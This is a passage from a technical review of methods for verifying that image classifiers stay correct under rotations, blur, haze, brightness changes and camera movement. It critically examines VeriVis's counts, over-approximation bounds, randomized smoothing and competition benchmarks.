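places. The 33,856 positions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels are 184 × 184, which implies a mask of 41 by 41 pixels. For the driving networks, the numbers imply a mask of 21 by 21.

Translation by up to 10 pixels in each direction has 21 × 21 = 441 settings, but the table gives 400. Leaving out the unchanged picture would explain only one of the 41 missing settings. If VeriVis tried only 400 shifts, it didn't check the whole stated range.

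The bound of roughly n × n changes for rotation is loose because it assumes that each of the n pixels could move to almost any other position, while a rotating pixel moves only along a circle. Over a small range of angles α radians wide, a position (i, j) crosses about (|i| + |j|)·α grid lines. For −2 to 2 degrees, α is 0.0698. In a picture 224 pixels wide, |i| + |j| averages 112, so a position crosses about 7.8 lines on average, and all 50,176 positions make about 392,000 crossings. Positions a quarter turn apart cross at the same angles, which leaves about 98,000 different angles.

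This is close to the 95,496 in the table. The same estimate for a picture 299 pixels wide is about 233,000, also close to the table's 225,552. For a fixed range of angles, the number therefore grows with the cube of the picture's width, or n^1.5, rather than n².

In one version of the paper, the introduction gives 95,496 as the number of rotations for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, while the table gives that number for 224 by 224. The estimate also shows that the table is right. The later version by Pei and colleagues keeps the table and drops the sentence from the introduction.

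### Testing fifteen systems

Pei and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, five commercial services (from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon) and four networks that steer a car. These systems were prominent in 2017, but the results are weak evidence about current ones. They used ten photographs per property in most experiments, with k = 1 for the classifiers and t = 0.1 for the driving networks. VeriVis found violations in all fifteen systems.

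All the experiments ran on a laptop with a graphics card. The two slowest networks were VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and Rambo, which steers a car. Checking one photograph on them took between 0.3 and 1,863.5 seconds, depending on the transformation. The table shows some of these times in seconds.

| Transformation | VGG-19 | Rambo |
|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Brightness | 5.0 | 1.6 |
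| Contrast | 225.3 | 75.1 |
| Occlusion | 238.4 | 81.2 |
| Rotation | 714.5 | 242.1 |
| Shear | 1,863.5 | 596.6 |

Running the network takes most of this time, so the total depends mainly on the number of pictures. Classifying many pictures in parallel reduced the time per picture from 103.9 to 5.9 milliseconds for VGG-19, and from 33.6 to 0.17 milliseconds for Rambo.

Half an hour is practical for one photograph, but checking shear for 100,000 photographs at this speed would take almost six years. Wider ranges also quickly increase the time needed. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees, 15 times the range used here, combined with shifts of up to 24 pixels. Checking one photograph would require about 1.4 million angles, each with 49 × 49 shifts, or about 3.4 billion pictures, which would take VGG-19 almost ten months.

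Commercial services are slower still and charge for each picture. At a tenth of a cent per query and 0.9 seconds per answer, checking the 95,496 rotations of one photograph on Google's service would cost about $95 and take 24 hours. Pei and colleagues therefore tested the services on only seven transformations, leaving out contrast, rotation, shear, scale and translation.

### Violation counts and violation rates

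The average number of violations per photograph depends heavily on how many settings VeriVis tried. Reflection has three settings, so it can cause at most three violations per photograph, while shear can cause up to 250,000. Dividing the number of violations by the number of settings gives a fairer comparison. The table shows this rate for two networks that take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Transformation | Settings | MobileNet violations | MobileNet rate | VGG-19 violations | VGG-19 rate |
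|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 3 | 1.4 | 47% | 1.2 | 40% |
| Average smoothing | 9 | 3.7 | 41% | 2.5 | 28% |
| Brightness | 200 | 23.2 | 12% | 42.3 | 21% |
| Translation | 400 | 61 | 15% | 49.7 | 12% |
| Contrast | 32,512 | 5,207.6 | 16% | 3,496.2 | 11% |
| Rotation | 95,496 | 11,459.3 | 12% | 25,307.7 | 27% |
| Scale | 244,036 | 1,239.7 | 0.5% | 2,455.8 | 1.0% |
| Shear | 250,000 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 61,592.9 | 25% |

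For MobileNet, rotation caused about 8,000 times as many violations as reflection, but a single reflection was almost four times as likely as a single rotation to cause one. The higher rate for reflections is unsurprising, since two of the three turn the picture upside down, while the rotations stay within 2 degrees.

These rates are rough because each is based on only ten photographs. MobileNet's average of 10.1 violations for shear means 101 in total, which could all come from one photograph. The numbers of settings are also maximums. The figure for contrast, 32,512, is about half of 255 × 255, which suggests that it includes equal fractions such as 1/2 and 2/4 as separate settings. Without duplicates, there would be only about 20,000.

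The rates are also not probabilities for a randomly chosen angle, because critical angles are unevenly spaced and 12% of them may cover more or less than 12% of the range. In the nine-pixel example, one picture appears across a 30-degree range and another across less than 6 degrees, but each counts once.

Pei and colleagues also looked at which settings caused violations. For one photograph, MobileNet tended to fail when average smoothing used a square wider than 6 pixels, a threshold a developer could find with a few tests. But they found no obvious pattern for brightness, so leaving out part of the list would make the method unsound.

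### The two headline results

The abstract presents the 31.7% of photographs without a violation as a general result, but it is only MobileNet's average over these four transformations, each applied to 100,000 photographs:

| Transformation | Settings | Photographs verified |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 4 | 28.5% |
| Erosion | 4 | 34.6% |
| Dilation | 4 | 31.0% |
| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% |

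A proof for one photograph therefore required checking only three or four pictures, which anyone could have tested without calculating critical values. Pei and colleagues report that the share of verified photographs falls for transformations with more settings, but they give no percentages for rotation or shear. At most 28.5% of the photographs passed the check for median smoothing, so no more than that can have passed all four properties.

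The other headline result, that VeriVis finds up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient search, comes from only two networks, MobileNet and one driving network. The comparison includes every harmful brightness setting, although an attacker needs only one. If a photograph has 35 harmful settings and gradient search finds one, VeriVis finds 35 times as many violations, but both methods show that the property is false.

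The result may still point to a weakness of gradient search. VeriVis found an average of 23.2 brightness violations per photograph on MobileNet and 35.6 on the driving network. If the comparison used the same photographs, a ratio of 64.8 would mean that gradient search found an average of only 0.4 or 0.5 per photograph. It would then have found none in at least some photographs, though those may have had no violations.

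A developer has little reason to use gradient search for brightness. Trying all 200 settings took 5 seconds on VGG-19, and the result is conclusive.

### Retraining on the violations

A developer can add the pictures that caused violations to the training data. Pei and colleagues did this for average smoothing, brightness and translation with VGG-16, which had the highest error rate of the six ImageNet networks. They then counted violations on ten randomly chosen test photographs. In one version of the experiment, the added pictures came from the same ten photographs, so the network could have memorised them, and in the other they came from different photographs.

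Retraining reduced the average number of violations in both versions. The largest reduction with different photographs was 60.2%, according to the later paper by Pei and colleagues. This is encouraging because it suggests that the network learned something about the transformation, not only about particular pictures.

But local safety requires zero violations. VGG-16 had 39.4 brightness violations per photograph in the main experiment, and a reduction of 60.2% would leave about 16. The paper doesn't report how many photographs had no violations after retraining, or whether the network became less accurate on unchanged photographs.

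### Rounding and interpolation

A list of critical values is complete only for one exact way of computing the picture. For contrast changes, the paper uses all fractions m/n, where m and n are whole numbers up to 255. These fractions produce every possible picture if the program rounds each multiplied pixel value down, but they miss some if it rounds to the nearest whole number. For example, multiplying the pixel values 150 and 250 by 1.003 gives 150.45 and 250.75, which round to 150 and 251. The list contains no fraction between 1 and 255/254, or about 1.0039. Multiplying by 1 gives 150 and 250, and multiplying by 255/254 gives 151 and 251 after rounding, so the list misses the pair 150 and 251.

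Brightness has a similar exception. Some programs round exact halves to the nearest even number, so adding 0.5 turns a pixel value of 1 into 2 but leaves 120 unchanged. No whole-number shift can do this. A difference of one step in a few pixels will rarely change a label, but a proof must still account for it. If the attacker has only the settings on the list, the developer can avoid both problems by allowing only those settings.

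Rotation raises a larger problem. The algorithm assumes that each new pixel copies one original pixel, which makes edges jagged. Many programs produce smoother pictures by interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 100 and 200, and the picture shifts by a fraction s of a pixel. With copying, the new pixel is 100 for small s and 200 for large s. With interpolation, it is

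(1 − s)·100 + s·200

which takes all 101 whole-number values from 100 to 200 after rounding. The number of pictures now depends on the content too, because pixels in a blank sky hardly change while those along the edge of a sign change often. A developer would need a new list for each photograph.

A rough estimate for a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, rotated from −2 to 2 degrees, shows how long checking every image could take. Each position moves across about 7.8 pixels on average, counting horizontal and vertical movement together. If neighbouring pixels differ by 10 steps on average, each new pixel changes its value up to about 78 times. Across all 50,176 pixels, that is up to 3.9 million changes, mostly at different angles. At the speed measured for VGG-19, checking all the resulting images would take about 8 hours instead of 12 minutes, and up to three times as long for a colour picture.

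Pei and colleagues made their pictures with OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, but don't say which interpolation method they used. If the program blended pixels, the 95,496 angles would not have produced every possible picture, and a photograph that passed at all of them could still have a violation at an angle in between.

A camera usually records a larger picture than the network accepts, and software then shrinks it. If the rotation happens before the shrinking, the size of the camera picture determines the number of critical angles. A square picture 1,000 pixels wide would have about 8.5 million, even without interpolation.

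## What can be proved when the images are too many to list?

A verifier can prove a property for millions of rotated pictures by checking a simpler set that contains them all, known as an over-approximation. If the classifier gives the same label to everything in the simpler set, it also gives that label to every rotated picture. If the label changes somewhere in the simpler set, the picture where it changes may be one that no rotation produces, so the verifier may have to answer "unknown". This happens less often when the simpler set closely fits the rotated pictures.

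### Bounding one pixel

For example, suppose a pixel 28.5 positions to the right of the picture's centre has the value 100. The pixel above it has the value 200 and the one below it has 120. The attacker may rotate the picture by any angle c from −2 to 2 degrees. To find the new value at this position, the program turns the position back by c and blends the original pixels around the point where it lands. This point moves up or down by about half a pixel per degree and hardly moves sideways. If positive angles move it up, the new value is approximately

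100 + 50c for c ≥ 0, and 100 − 10c for c < 0

There are several ways to enclose these values:

- An interval ignores the angle: 100 ≤ value ≤ 200.
- Linear bounds are straight lines that depend on the angle: 100 ≤ value ≤ 160 + 20c.
- Piecewise linear bounds combine several lines. Here the lower bound is the larger of 100 − 10c and 100 + 50c, and the upper bound is still 160 + 20c.

| Angle c | True value | Interval | Linear bounds | Piecewise linear bounds |
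|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 120 | 100 to 200 | 100 to 120 | 120 |
| −1 | 110 | 100 to 200 | 100 to 140 | 110 to 140 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 to 200 | 100 to 160 | 100 to 160 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 to 200 | 100 to 180 | 150 to 180 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 to 200 | 100 to 200 | 200 |

The gap between the lower and upper bounds, averaged over all angles, is 100 for the interval, 60 for the linear bounds and 30 for the piecewise linear bounds. The linear bounds therefore enclose 40% less area than the interval, and the piecewise linear bounds enclose half as much area as the linear bounds.

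### Passing the bounds through the network

Linear bounds also preserve some of the connection between pixels. Suppose a second pixel lies 28.5 positions to the left of the centre, with the same values above and below it as the first. When the picture turns, the second pixel's source point moves down as the first pixel's moves up. The intervals allow both pixels to have the value 200 at once, although no angle produces this.

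Suppose the network adds the two values, subtracts 350 and replaces a negative result with 0. The lead of "stop" over "yield" is 20 minus this result. With the intervals, the sum can reach 400 and the result can reach 50, so the lead could be as low as −30 and the verifier answers "unknown". With the linear bounds, the sum is at most

(160 + 20c) + (160 − 20c) = 320

The result is therefore always 0 and the lead is always 20, which proves the property.

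A real network repeats such steps in many layers. The verifier uses the bounds on each layer to calculate bounds on the next. If a sum could be either positive or negative, the bounds don't determine whether the network will replace it with 0. The verifier can enclose both possibilities with straight lines, which adds some error, or examine them as separate cases, which takes time. If the final bounds keep the correct label's score above every other label's, the property is true.

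### Earlier geometric verifiers

Kouvaros and Lomuscio added the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers. They then translated the combined network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They handled translation, scaling, contrast and brightness, and described the method as complete.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classifies the 2018 method as a loose over-approximation because it uses an L-infinity ball. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also co-wrote this paper. The two descriptions may refer to different steps, since the 2018 method adds a separate layer of pixel changes to simulate shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

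In 2019, Singh and colleagues enclosed each pixel value of the rotated image in an interval, and Balunović and colleagues introduced linear bounds with their tool DeepG. In 2020, Mohapatra and colleagues split the transformation into network layers. Batten and colleagues, who say this gives looser bounds with standard verifiers, extended DeepG's approach to piecewise linear bounds.

### Fitting bounds that hold at every angle

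Batten and colleagues choose random parameter values and calculate the pixel's value at each. To choose where to divide the parameter range in two, they fit a single line and find the sample where it fits worst. They then fit a line to each part by solving a small linear program. For the lower bound, each line must stay below the sampled values in the whole range while being as close as possible to those in its own part.

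These lines may still be wrong between the samples. In the example above, suppose the program samples only the angles −2, −1, 1 and 2. The best single line below these four values is 130 + 20c. At c = 0 this line gives 130, but the true value is 100, so the lower bound is 30 too high.

To correct this, the method calculates how fast the error can change, a limit known as a Lipschitz constant. Here the error changes by at most 30 per degree. At 0.5 degrees it is 140 − 125 = 15, so it cannot exceed

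15 + 30 × 0.5 = 30

anywhere between 0 and 1 degree. The same calculation gives 30 for the angles from −1 to 0, and 0 for the rest of the range. Lowering the line by 30 gives 100 + 20c, which is a valid bound at every angle.

In general, the program keeps splitting the range until the largest error it has found is within a chosen tolerance of the calculated limit. The paper's pseudocode returns the largest error found, which could be slightly less than the true maximum, so a sound implementation must also lower the bound by the tolerance.

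### What the tighter bounds achieve

Batten and colleagues compared linear and piecewise linear bounds on 50 handwritten digits per test, with a 30-minute limit per digit. One network had two layers of 256 neurons, another had six such layers, and the third had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the 50 digits.

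| Network | Transformation | Proved, linear | Proved, piecewise | Counterexample, linear | Counterexample, piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Shear (0.2) | 20 | 26 | 80 | 74 |
| Six layers | Shear (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 68 |
| Six layers | Scale (1.3) | 0 | 0 | 24 | 78 |
| Convolutional | Rotation (10 degrees) | 20 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Convolutional | Shear (0.2) | 18 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional | Scale (1.3) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
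| Convolutional | Translation (0.15) | 0 | 32 | 2 | 0 |

The abstract's claim of "up to 32% more verification cases" appears to refer to proofs on the convolutional network. For shear, the proportion of digits with a proof rose by 32 percentage points (16 digits), from 18% to 50%.

The counterexamples need more caution because some are images that no shear produces. On the two-layer network, switching from linear to piecewise bounds lowered the share of sheared digits with a counterexample from 80% to 74% and raised the share with a proof by the same six points. A digit with a real counterexample cannot also have a valid proof, so the linear method's counterexamples for at least three digits were not real. Some of the many counterexamples for the six-layer network may also be unreal, so they show that the verifier finished but not necessarily that an attacker could succeed.

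Tighter bounds can also save time because, although each line adds constraints, the verifier may need to examine fewer cases. The average time for a rotation on the convolutional network fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds. On the two-layer network, which was already easy to verify, it rose from 0.7 to 3.7 seconds.

A developer can also divide the range of angles and verify each part separately. A pixel's curve is nearly straight over a small range, so linear bounds fit well. For a 30-degree rotation of handwritten digits, divided into ten parts, DeepG proved the property for 87.8% of the digits. Batten and colleagues proved it for 90.8% with linear bounds and 92.9% with piecewise bounds. Piecewise bounds thus account for less than half of the gain over DeepG, and the rest came from other improvements, including a more precise verifier.

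However, the full range is proved only if every part succeeds. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 parts. The verifier succeeded on 82.1% of the parts, but on all 200 for only 15% of the digits. The paper also reuses intermediate results from one part when verifying others, which made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times faster in tests with smaller rotations.

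### Blur as a single input

For some transformations, a verifier can represent the set of possible images exactly. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) does this for blurring and sharpening. In both, each new pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixels under a kernel, which is a small grid of weights.

An identity kernel has a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere, so it leaves the picture unchanged. A 3 by 3 kernel for diagonal motion blur has a weight of 1/3 in the centre, the top right corner and the bottom left corner. Brückner and Lomuscio move gradually from one kernel to the other with a strength z between 0 and 1:

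| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | z/3 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 − 2z/3 | 0 |
| Bottom | z/3 | 0 | 0 |

The weights always add up to 1, which preserves the picture's brightness. If the centre pixel has the value 120 and the two corner pixels have 180 and 210, the new value is

(1 − 2z/3)·120 + (z/3)·180 + (z/3)·210 = 120 + 50z

Every pixel is a linear function of z in the same way. To calculate these functions, a developer writes the kernel as A·z + B, where A and B are grids of fixed numbers, and applies each grid to the picture I. With ∗ for applying a kernel, the blurred picture is

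(I ∗ A)·z + (I ∗ B)

The developer adds this calculation to the front of the network as an extra layer. The combined network has a single input, z, and the property requires the correct label for every z from 0 to 1. A standard verifier can check this without a special method for blur. A hazy image also depends linearly on the strength of the haze, and Brückner and Lomuscio note that haze is the only effect Paterson and colleagues verified formally.

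An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed covered every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. It let each pixel vary independently between the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood. For 3 by 3 kernels, it proved robustness for at most 30% of the images on small networks, and sometimes for none. Brückner and Lomuscio report that the earlier method proved nothing on the networks they used, while their own proved most properties for small kernels and weak effects. Their method succeeds more often partly because the property it proves is narrower. For example, a proof for diagonal motion blur doesn't cover blur in another direction.

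The range of z is continuous, whereas Pei and colleagues tried a list of whole-number kernel sizes. But an intermediate z mixes the sharp image with the fully blurred one. With a large motion-blur kernel, this produces a long, faint streak rather than the short streak that a smaller camera movement would leave.

Some blur models are not linear. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, the developers trained a small network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur function because verifiers could not handle the function directly.

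When there is only one input, z, a verifier can often settle a property by splitting z's range. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) found that this is much harder with many independent inputs. Their system compresses a picture into a few numbers, transmits them by radio, and then reconstructs and classifies the picture. The attacker adds noise to the transmitted numbers, and the picture may also be blurred by a kernel with one strength parameter.

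| Numbers transmitted | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

The table gives the results of NeuralSAT, one of the two verifiers Le and colleagues used, on 300 properties per row. It mainly shows that proofs become harder to find as more numbers are transmitted. Le and colleagues conclude that transmitting fewer numbers makes the system more secure, but an ordinary attack program broke 106 properties with 16 numbers and only 91 with 64.

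### Voting over random rotations

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead of enclosing the pictures. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of its input, runs the original network on each and returns the most frequent label. Researchers first altered the copies with random pixel noise. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) used random rotations and shifts.

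Suppose the angles follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of σ. If an attacker first rotates the picture by 10 degrees, the bell curve moves by 10 degrees. The old and new curves still overlap, so the votes can change only by a limited amount. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label, and q an upper bound on the probability of any other. The most frequent label stays the same for all rotations up to

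r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.84 and q = 0.16, it gives about 1 and −1, so r is about 30 degrees if σ is 30 degrees.

The program estimates p and q from a limited number of votes, so the result holds only with a stated confidence, which was 99% in these experiments. If the votes are too close, the classifier abstains.

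### Why interpolation breaks the argument

The formula assumes that rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives the same result as rotating it once by 30. This is true of ideal rotations, but interpolation blurs the picture slightly each time. A shift along a single row of pixels has the same problem:

| Operation | Resulting row |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 100, 0, 0 |
| Shift by half a pixel | 0, 50, 50, 0 |
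| Shift by another half pixel | 0, 25, 50, 25 |
| Shift the original by one whole pixel | 0, 0, 100, 0 |

The last two rows should match, but their L2 distance is about 61, or 0.24 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the same reason, rotating a picture and then rotating it back does not restore the original.

Fischer and colleagues handle this error with a second vote. For each random rotation, the program also adds many samples of random pixel noise, which makes the result robust to L2 changes up to some size E. If E is larger than the interpolation error, the argument holds again. They also blur the pictures and mask their edges to reduce the error.

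### Heuristic, distributional and individual guarantees

The simplest version ignores the interpolation error and gives no guarantee, but is still a useful defence. Fischer and colleagues attacked ordinary networks by trying 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees and keeping the worst. Voting raised accuracy under this attack from 26% to 85% on CIFAR10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet.

A distributional guarantee applies to pictures drawn from the same source as the developer's collection. One version estimates an E large enough for a stated share of such pictures. The table gives this share and the percentage of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labeled correctly with a certificate covering each angle. Restricted ImageNet is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

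| Collection | Share covered by E | Original network | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 98 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 85 |
| CIFAR10 | 99 | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 99 | 78 | 64 | 62 | 56 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 75 | 38 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 99 | 38 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

Covering more pictures makes E larger, which requires a stronger guarantee against pixel noise. Fewer pictures achieve that guarantee, as the two rows for ImageNet show.

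The ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet results are also weaker than the others. Finding the largest interpolation error over all permitted rotations took too long for large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error from ten random rotations. They acknowledge that the certificate then formally covers only random attacks. An attacker who searches for the worst angle could find one whose error exceeds the estimate.

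An individual guarantee applies to the particular picture a system receives in use. That picture may show a sign that someone has already rotated, and the system has neither the original picture nor the angle. For each pixel, Fischer and colleagues calculate a range of values that covers every original that could have produced the received picture. In one example, rotations between 23 and 26 degrees limited one original pixel to values between 0.73 and 1. The program then finds an E large enough for all these originals. This method does not depend on where the picture came from, but it is slower and gives looser bounds.

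For geometric transformations, Fischer and colleagues class the proofs from pixel-wise bounds as distributional in this sense. The developer proves robustness for a collection of known originals and expects similar results on new pictures. The proof for one original is certain, but a car can't use it to check whether someone has changed the label of the sign in front of it by rotating the sign. The version of smoothing in the table can also provide such certificates if E is large enough for the original. Fischer and colleagues used it to certify that 91 of 100 rotated digits had the same, correct label as their originals.

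### Cost and later work on smoothing

Voting makes each classification slow. On ImageNet, using 50 random rotations and 2,500 noise samples for each rotation required 125,000 runs of the network per picture, which took about 100 seconds.

Later methods extend the approach to more transformations. *TSS* (2020) adapts the random changes to each transformation and reports significantly better results than earlier methods. According to *GSmooth* (2022), both *TSS* and the method of Fischer and colleagues work only for transformations with convenient mathematical properties, such as rotation and translation, so *GSmooth* generalises smoothing to more complex ones. *General Lipschitz* (2023) claims better certificates than both on ImageNet for most of the transformations tested, including a combination of contrast and translation. These are the papers' own comparisons, and a method that does best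 on contrast may not do best on rotation.

### What each method promises

| Method | Meaning of a positive result | Why it may end without an answer | Networks reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every picture | True for every picture on the list | Too many pictures | ImageNet networks such as VGG-19 |
| Exact layer for blur or haze, with a complete verifier | True for the whole range | Out of time | About 160,000 constants in the system of Le and colleagues |
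| Pixel-wise bounds | True for the whole range | Out of time, or the enclosing set is too large | Up to six layers of 256 neurons, and small convolutional networks |
| Smoothing | True with a stated probability, for the voting classifier | Votes too close | ImageNet networks |

Completeness applies only to the set that the verifier is given. Batten and colleagues gave a complete verifier the enclosing set, so it could find a counterexample that was not a real rotation. Smoothing works for much larger networks because it does not require calculating bounds through every layer, but its guarantee does not apply to the original network.

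Some verifiers can handle larger networks than those in the table. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems for networks that classify small colour pictures and have 2.5 to 3.8 million constants. The largest network, VGGNet16, had 138 million. Its properties ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so the network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem was. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of network, had at most 76,000 constants because the team that proposed them kept them small to make verification easier.

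### How often the competition tests transformations

The 2025 competition had 25 sets of test problems. Among those with published descriptions, nine test whether a network still recognises a digit, object or road sign when its picture changes. Two of the nine are based on realistic transformations.

| Permitted changes | Sets of problems |
|---|---|
| Pixel changes limited by the L-infinity norm | Vision transformers, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs |
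| Pixel changes, apparently within fixed ranges | CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, CORA, YOLO |
| Realistic transformations | MetaRoom (camera movement), Dist Shift (shear imitated by a network) |

The descriptions of the four sets in the middle row do not name a norm. For CIFAR100, Kaulen and colleagues list 3,072 independent inputs, the number of values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture. This strongly suggests that the attacker can change every value separately. The entries for TinyImageNet and CORA are similar, and the description of YOLO mentions only bounded random changes.

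The count leaves out problem sets that are hard to classify. One reuses problems from earlier competitions, including some with bias fields, a photometric change to the image. Two others vary the inputs of an image-generating network. CCTSDB has no description, but it has only two independent inputs, so it probably does not use a norm ball.

The competition's file format may favour norm balls, because a separate range for each input is easy to write. To specify a rotation exactly, a developer has to build it into the network. MetaRoom uses a simpler method, which limits each pixel to the range between its lowest and highest calculated values during a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The camera's movement has one parameter, but the resulting property has 5,376 independent inputs, one for every value in the picture. A verifier therefore has to consider many pictures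 that no camera movement produces.

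## How can the transformations be made closer to physical reality?

A proof about a set of transformed pictures applies to a real camera only if the set contains the pictures the camera takes. Adding a constant to every pixel imitates dusk only roughly, and none of the twelve standard VeriVis transformations imitates fog or a camera turned to one side. A developer can get closer to reality by using a formula for the weather, the geometry of the camera, a manufacturer's description of its sensor, or a neural network trained on examples. Each option assumes something about the world that the verifier does not check.

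### Fog and haze filters

The simplest models are hand-written image filters. For example, the fog filter of Pei and colleagues applies average smoothing to a picture of fog, called a mask, and lays it over the photograph. VeriVis tried every permitted width of the smoothing square and found hundreds of violations in MobileNet, in Google's image-recognition service, and in one of the driving networks.

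Pei and colleagues use the width to simulate different amounts of fog. But averaging mainly spreads the fog in the mask more evenly and hardly changes its average density, so the width probably controls the fog's patchiness more than its thickness. A proof would cover this one mask at several degrees of smoothness, but not a fog bank with a different shape.

The haze formula of Paterson and colleagues needs no mask. With C for the colour of the haze and ε for its strength, it is

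x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

For example, suppose a red pixel on a stop sign has the values (180, 30, 40) and the haze is light grey, (220, 220, 220). At ε = 0.5, the red value becomes 0.5·180 + 0.5·220 = 200, and the green and blue values become 125 and 130. The pixel is now pale pink, and the gap between its red and green values has halved from 150 to 75.

The formula treats haze as uniform across the image, with the same ε for every pixel. But each metre of haze removes about the same fraction of the light that passes through it, so distant objects fade much more than near ones. If haze lets through 80% of the light from a sign 20 metres away, it lets through only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the light from trees 200 metres away. The formula would use 80% for both. This matters little for the German traffic sign photographs that Paterson and colleagues used, because they show hardly anything besides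 the sign, but it would matter much more for a picture of a whole road.

The simplification makes the property easy to verify. Paterson and colleagues give the verifier a variable ε between 0 and a chosen limit, set every pixel equal to the formula, and check whether any wrong label can score at least as high as the correct one. If no value of ε allows this, the property is true up to the limit. They ran this check for 30 pictures of one speed-limit sign on two small networks. In all 30 cases, the haze level at which the classifier first failed matched the level found by ordinary testing.

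These proofs apply to one haze colour. To cover a range of colours, a developer could replace the product ε·C with a new variable w for each colour channel and require w to lie between ε times the darkest permitted value and ε times the brightest. The pixel value is then (1 − ε)·x + w, which is still linear, so an ordinary verifier can handle it.

Not every filter is this convenient. For a camera that cannot cope with very bright and very dark areas at once, Paterson and colleagues use

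x′ = (x − 0.5·ε) / (1 − ε)

on a scale from 0 to 1, and set results outside the scale to 0 or 1. At ε = 0.5, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0, so detail disappears at both ends. Here the parameter is in the denominator, and the result is no longer linear in ε. They tested this effect but did not verify it formally.

Their blur filter is also limited because it blurs the whole picture equally. They intend it for a lens that is out of focus or has grease or water on it, but a drop of water blurs only the part of the picture behind it.

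### Turning the camera

Camera movement changes an image according to geometric laws, so a developer can calculate the change instead of imitating it. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) does this for flat objects such as road signs, road markings and runways.

In the standard camera model, an object Z metres in front of the camera and X metres to the right of its axis appears f·X/Z pixels to the right of the image's centre. The focal length f, measured in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. Dividing by Z makes distant objects look smaller.

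When a camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, a homography gives the place of each point in one picture from its place in the other. It is a grid H of 3 by 3 numbers. A point (u₀, v₀) in the first picture moves to

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

v = (H₂₁u₀ + H₂₂v₀ + H₂₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

The denominator accounts for distance. It is always 1 in rotation, shear and scaling, so parallel lines stay parallel. In a homography, parallel lines can converge, like the edges of a runway seen from an approaching aircraft.

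For example, suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a movement called yaw. Let a and b be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the new picture. The matching point in the original picture lies at these distances from the centre:

a₀ = f·(f·sin ψ + a·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ)

b₀ = f·b / (f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ)

The table shows three pixels for a focal length of 200 pixels and a turn of 5 degrees.

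| Position in the new picture (a, b) | Source in the original (a₀, b₀) | Horizontal difference | Vertical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (17.5, 0) | 17.5 | 0 |
| (100, 50) | (122.9, 52.5) | 22.9 | 2.5 |
| (−100, 50) | (−79.0, 48.1) | 21.0 | −1.9 |

The three pixels move by different amounts, whereas a plain shift would move them all equally. Two pixels at the same height come from different heights in the original, so horizontal edges become slanted. The movement is also large. Pei and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 10 pixels, which this camera would exceed with a turn of 3 degrees.

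To verify a property, Durand and colleagues use the piecewise linear bounds of Batten and colleagues, which require a limit on how fast a pixel's value can change with the angle. This limit is the highest speed at which a pixel's source moves, multiplied by the steepest difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Near ψ = 0 in the example, the source of the central pixel moves about 3.5 pixels per degree, and the source of the pixel at (100, 50) moves about 4.4.

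The speed has no limit where the denominator reaches zero, which could cause trouble. In the example, this happens for the pixel at (100, 50) when the camera turns by about 63 degrees. For the pictures Durand and colleagues used, the critical angles were between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they verified.

### Why the object has to be flat

A photograph does not record how far away things are. If everything in the picture lies on one flat surface, and the developer knows where that surface is relative to the camera, they can calculate the distance at each pixel from the pixel's position. Otherwise, they need more information.

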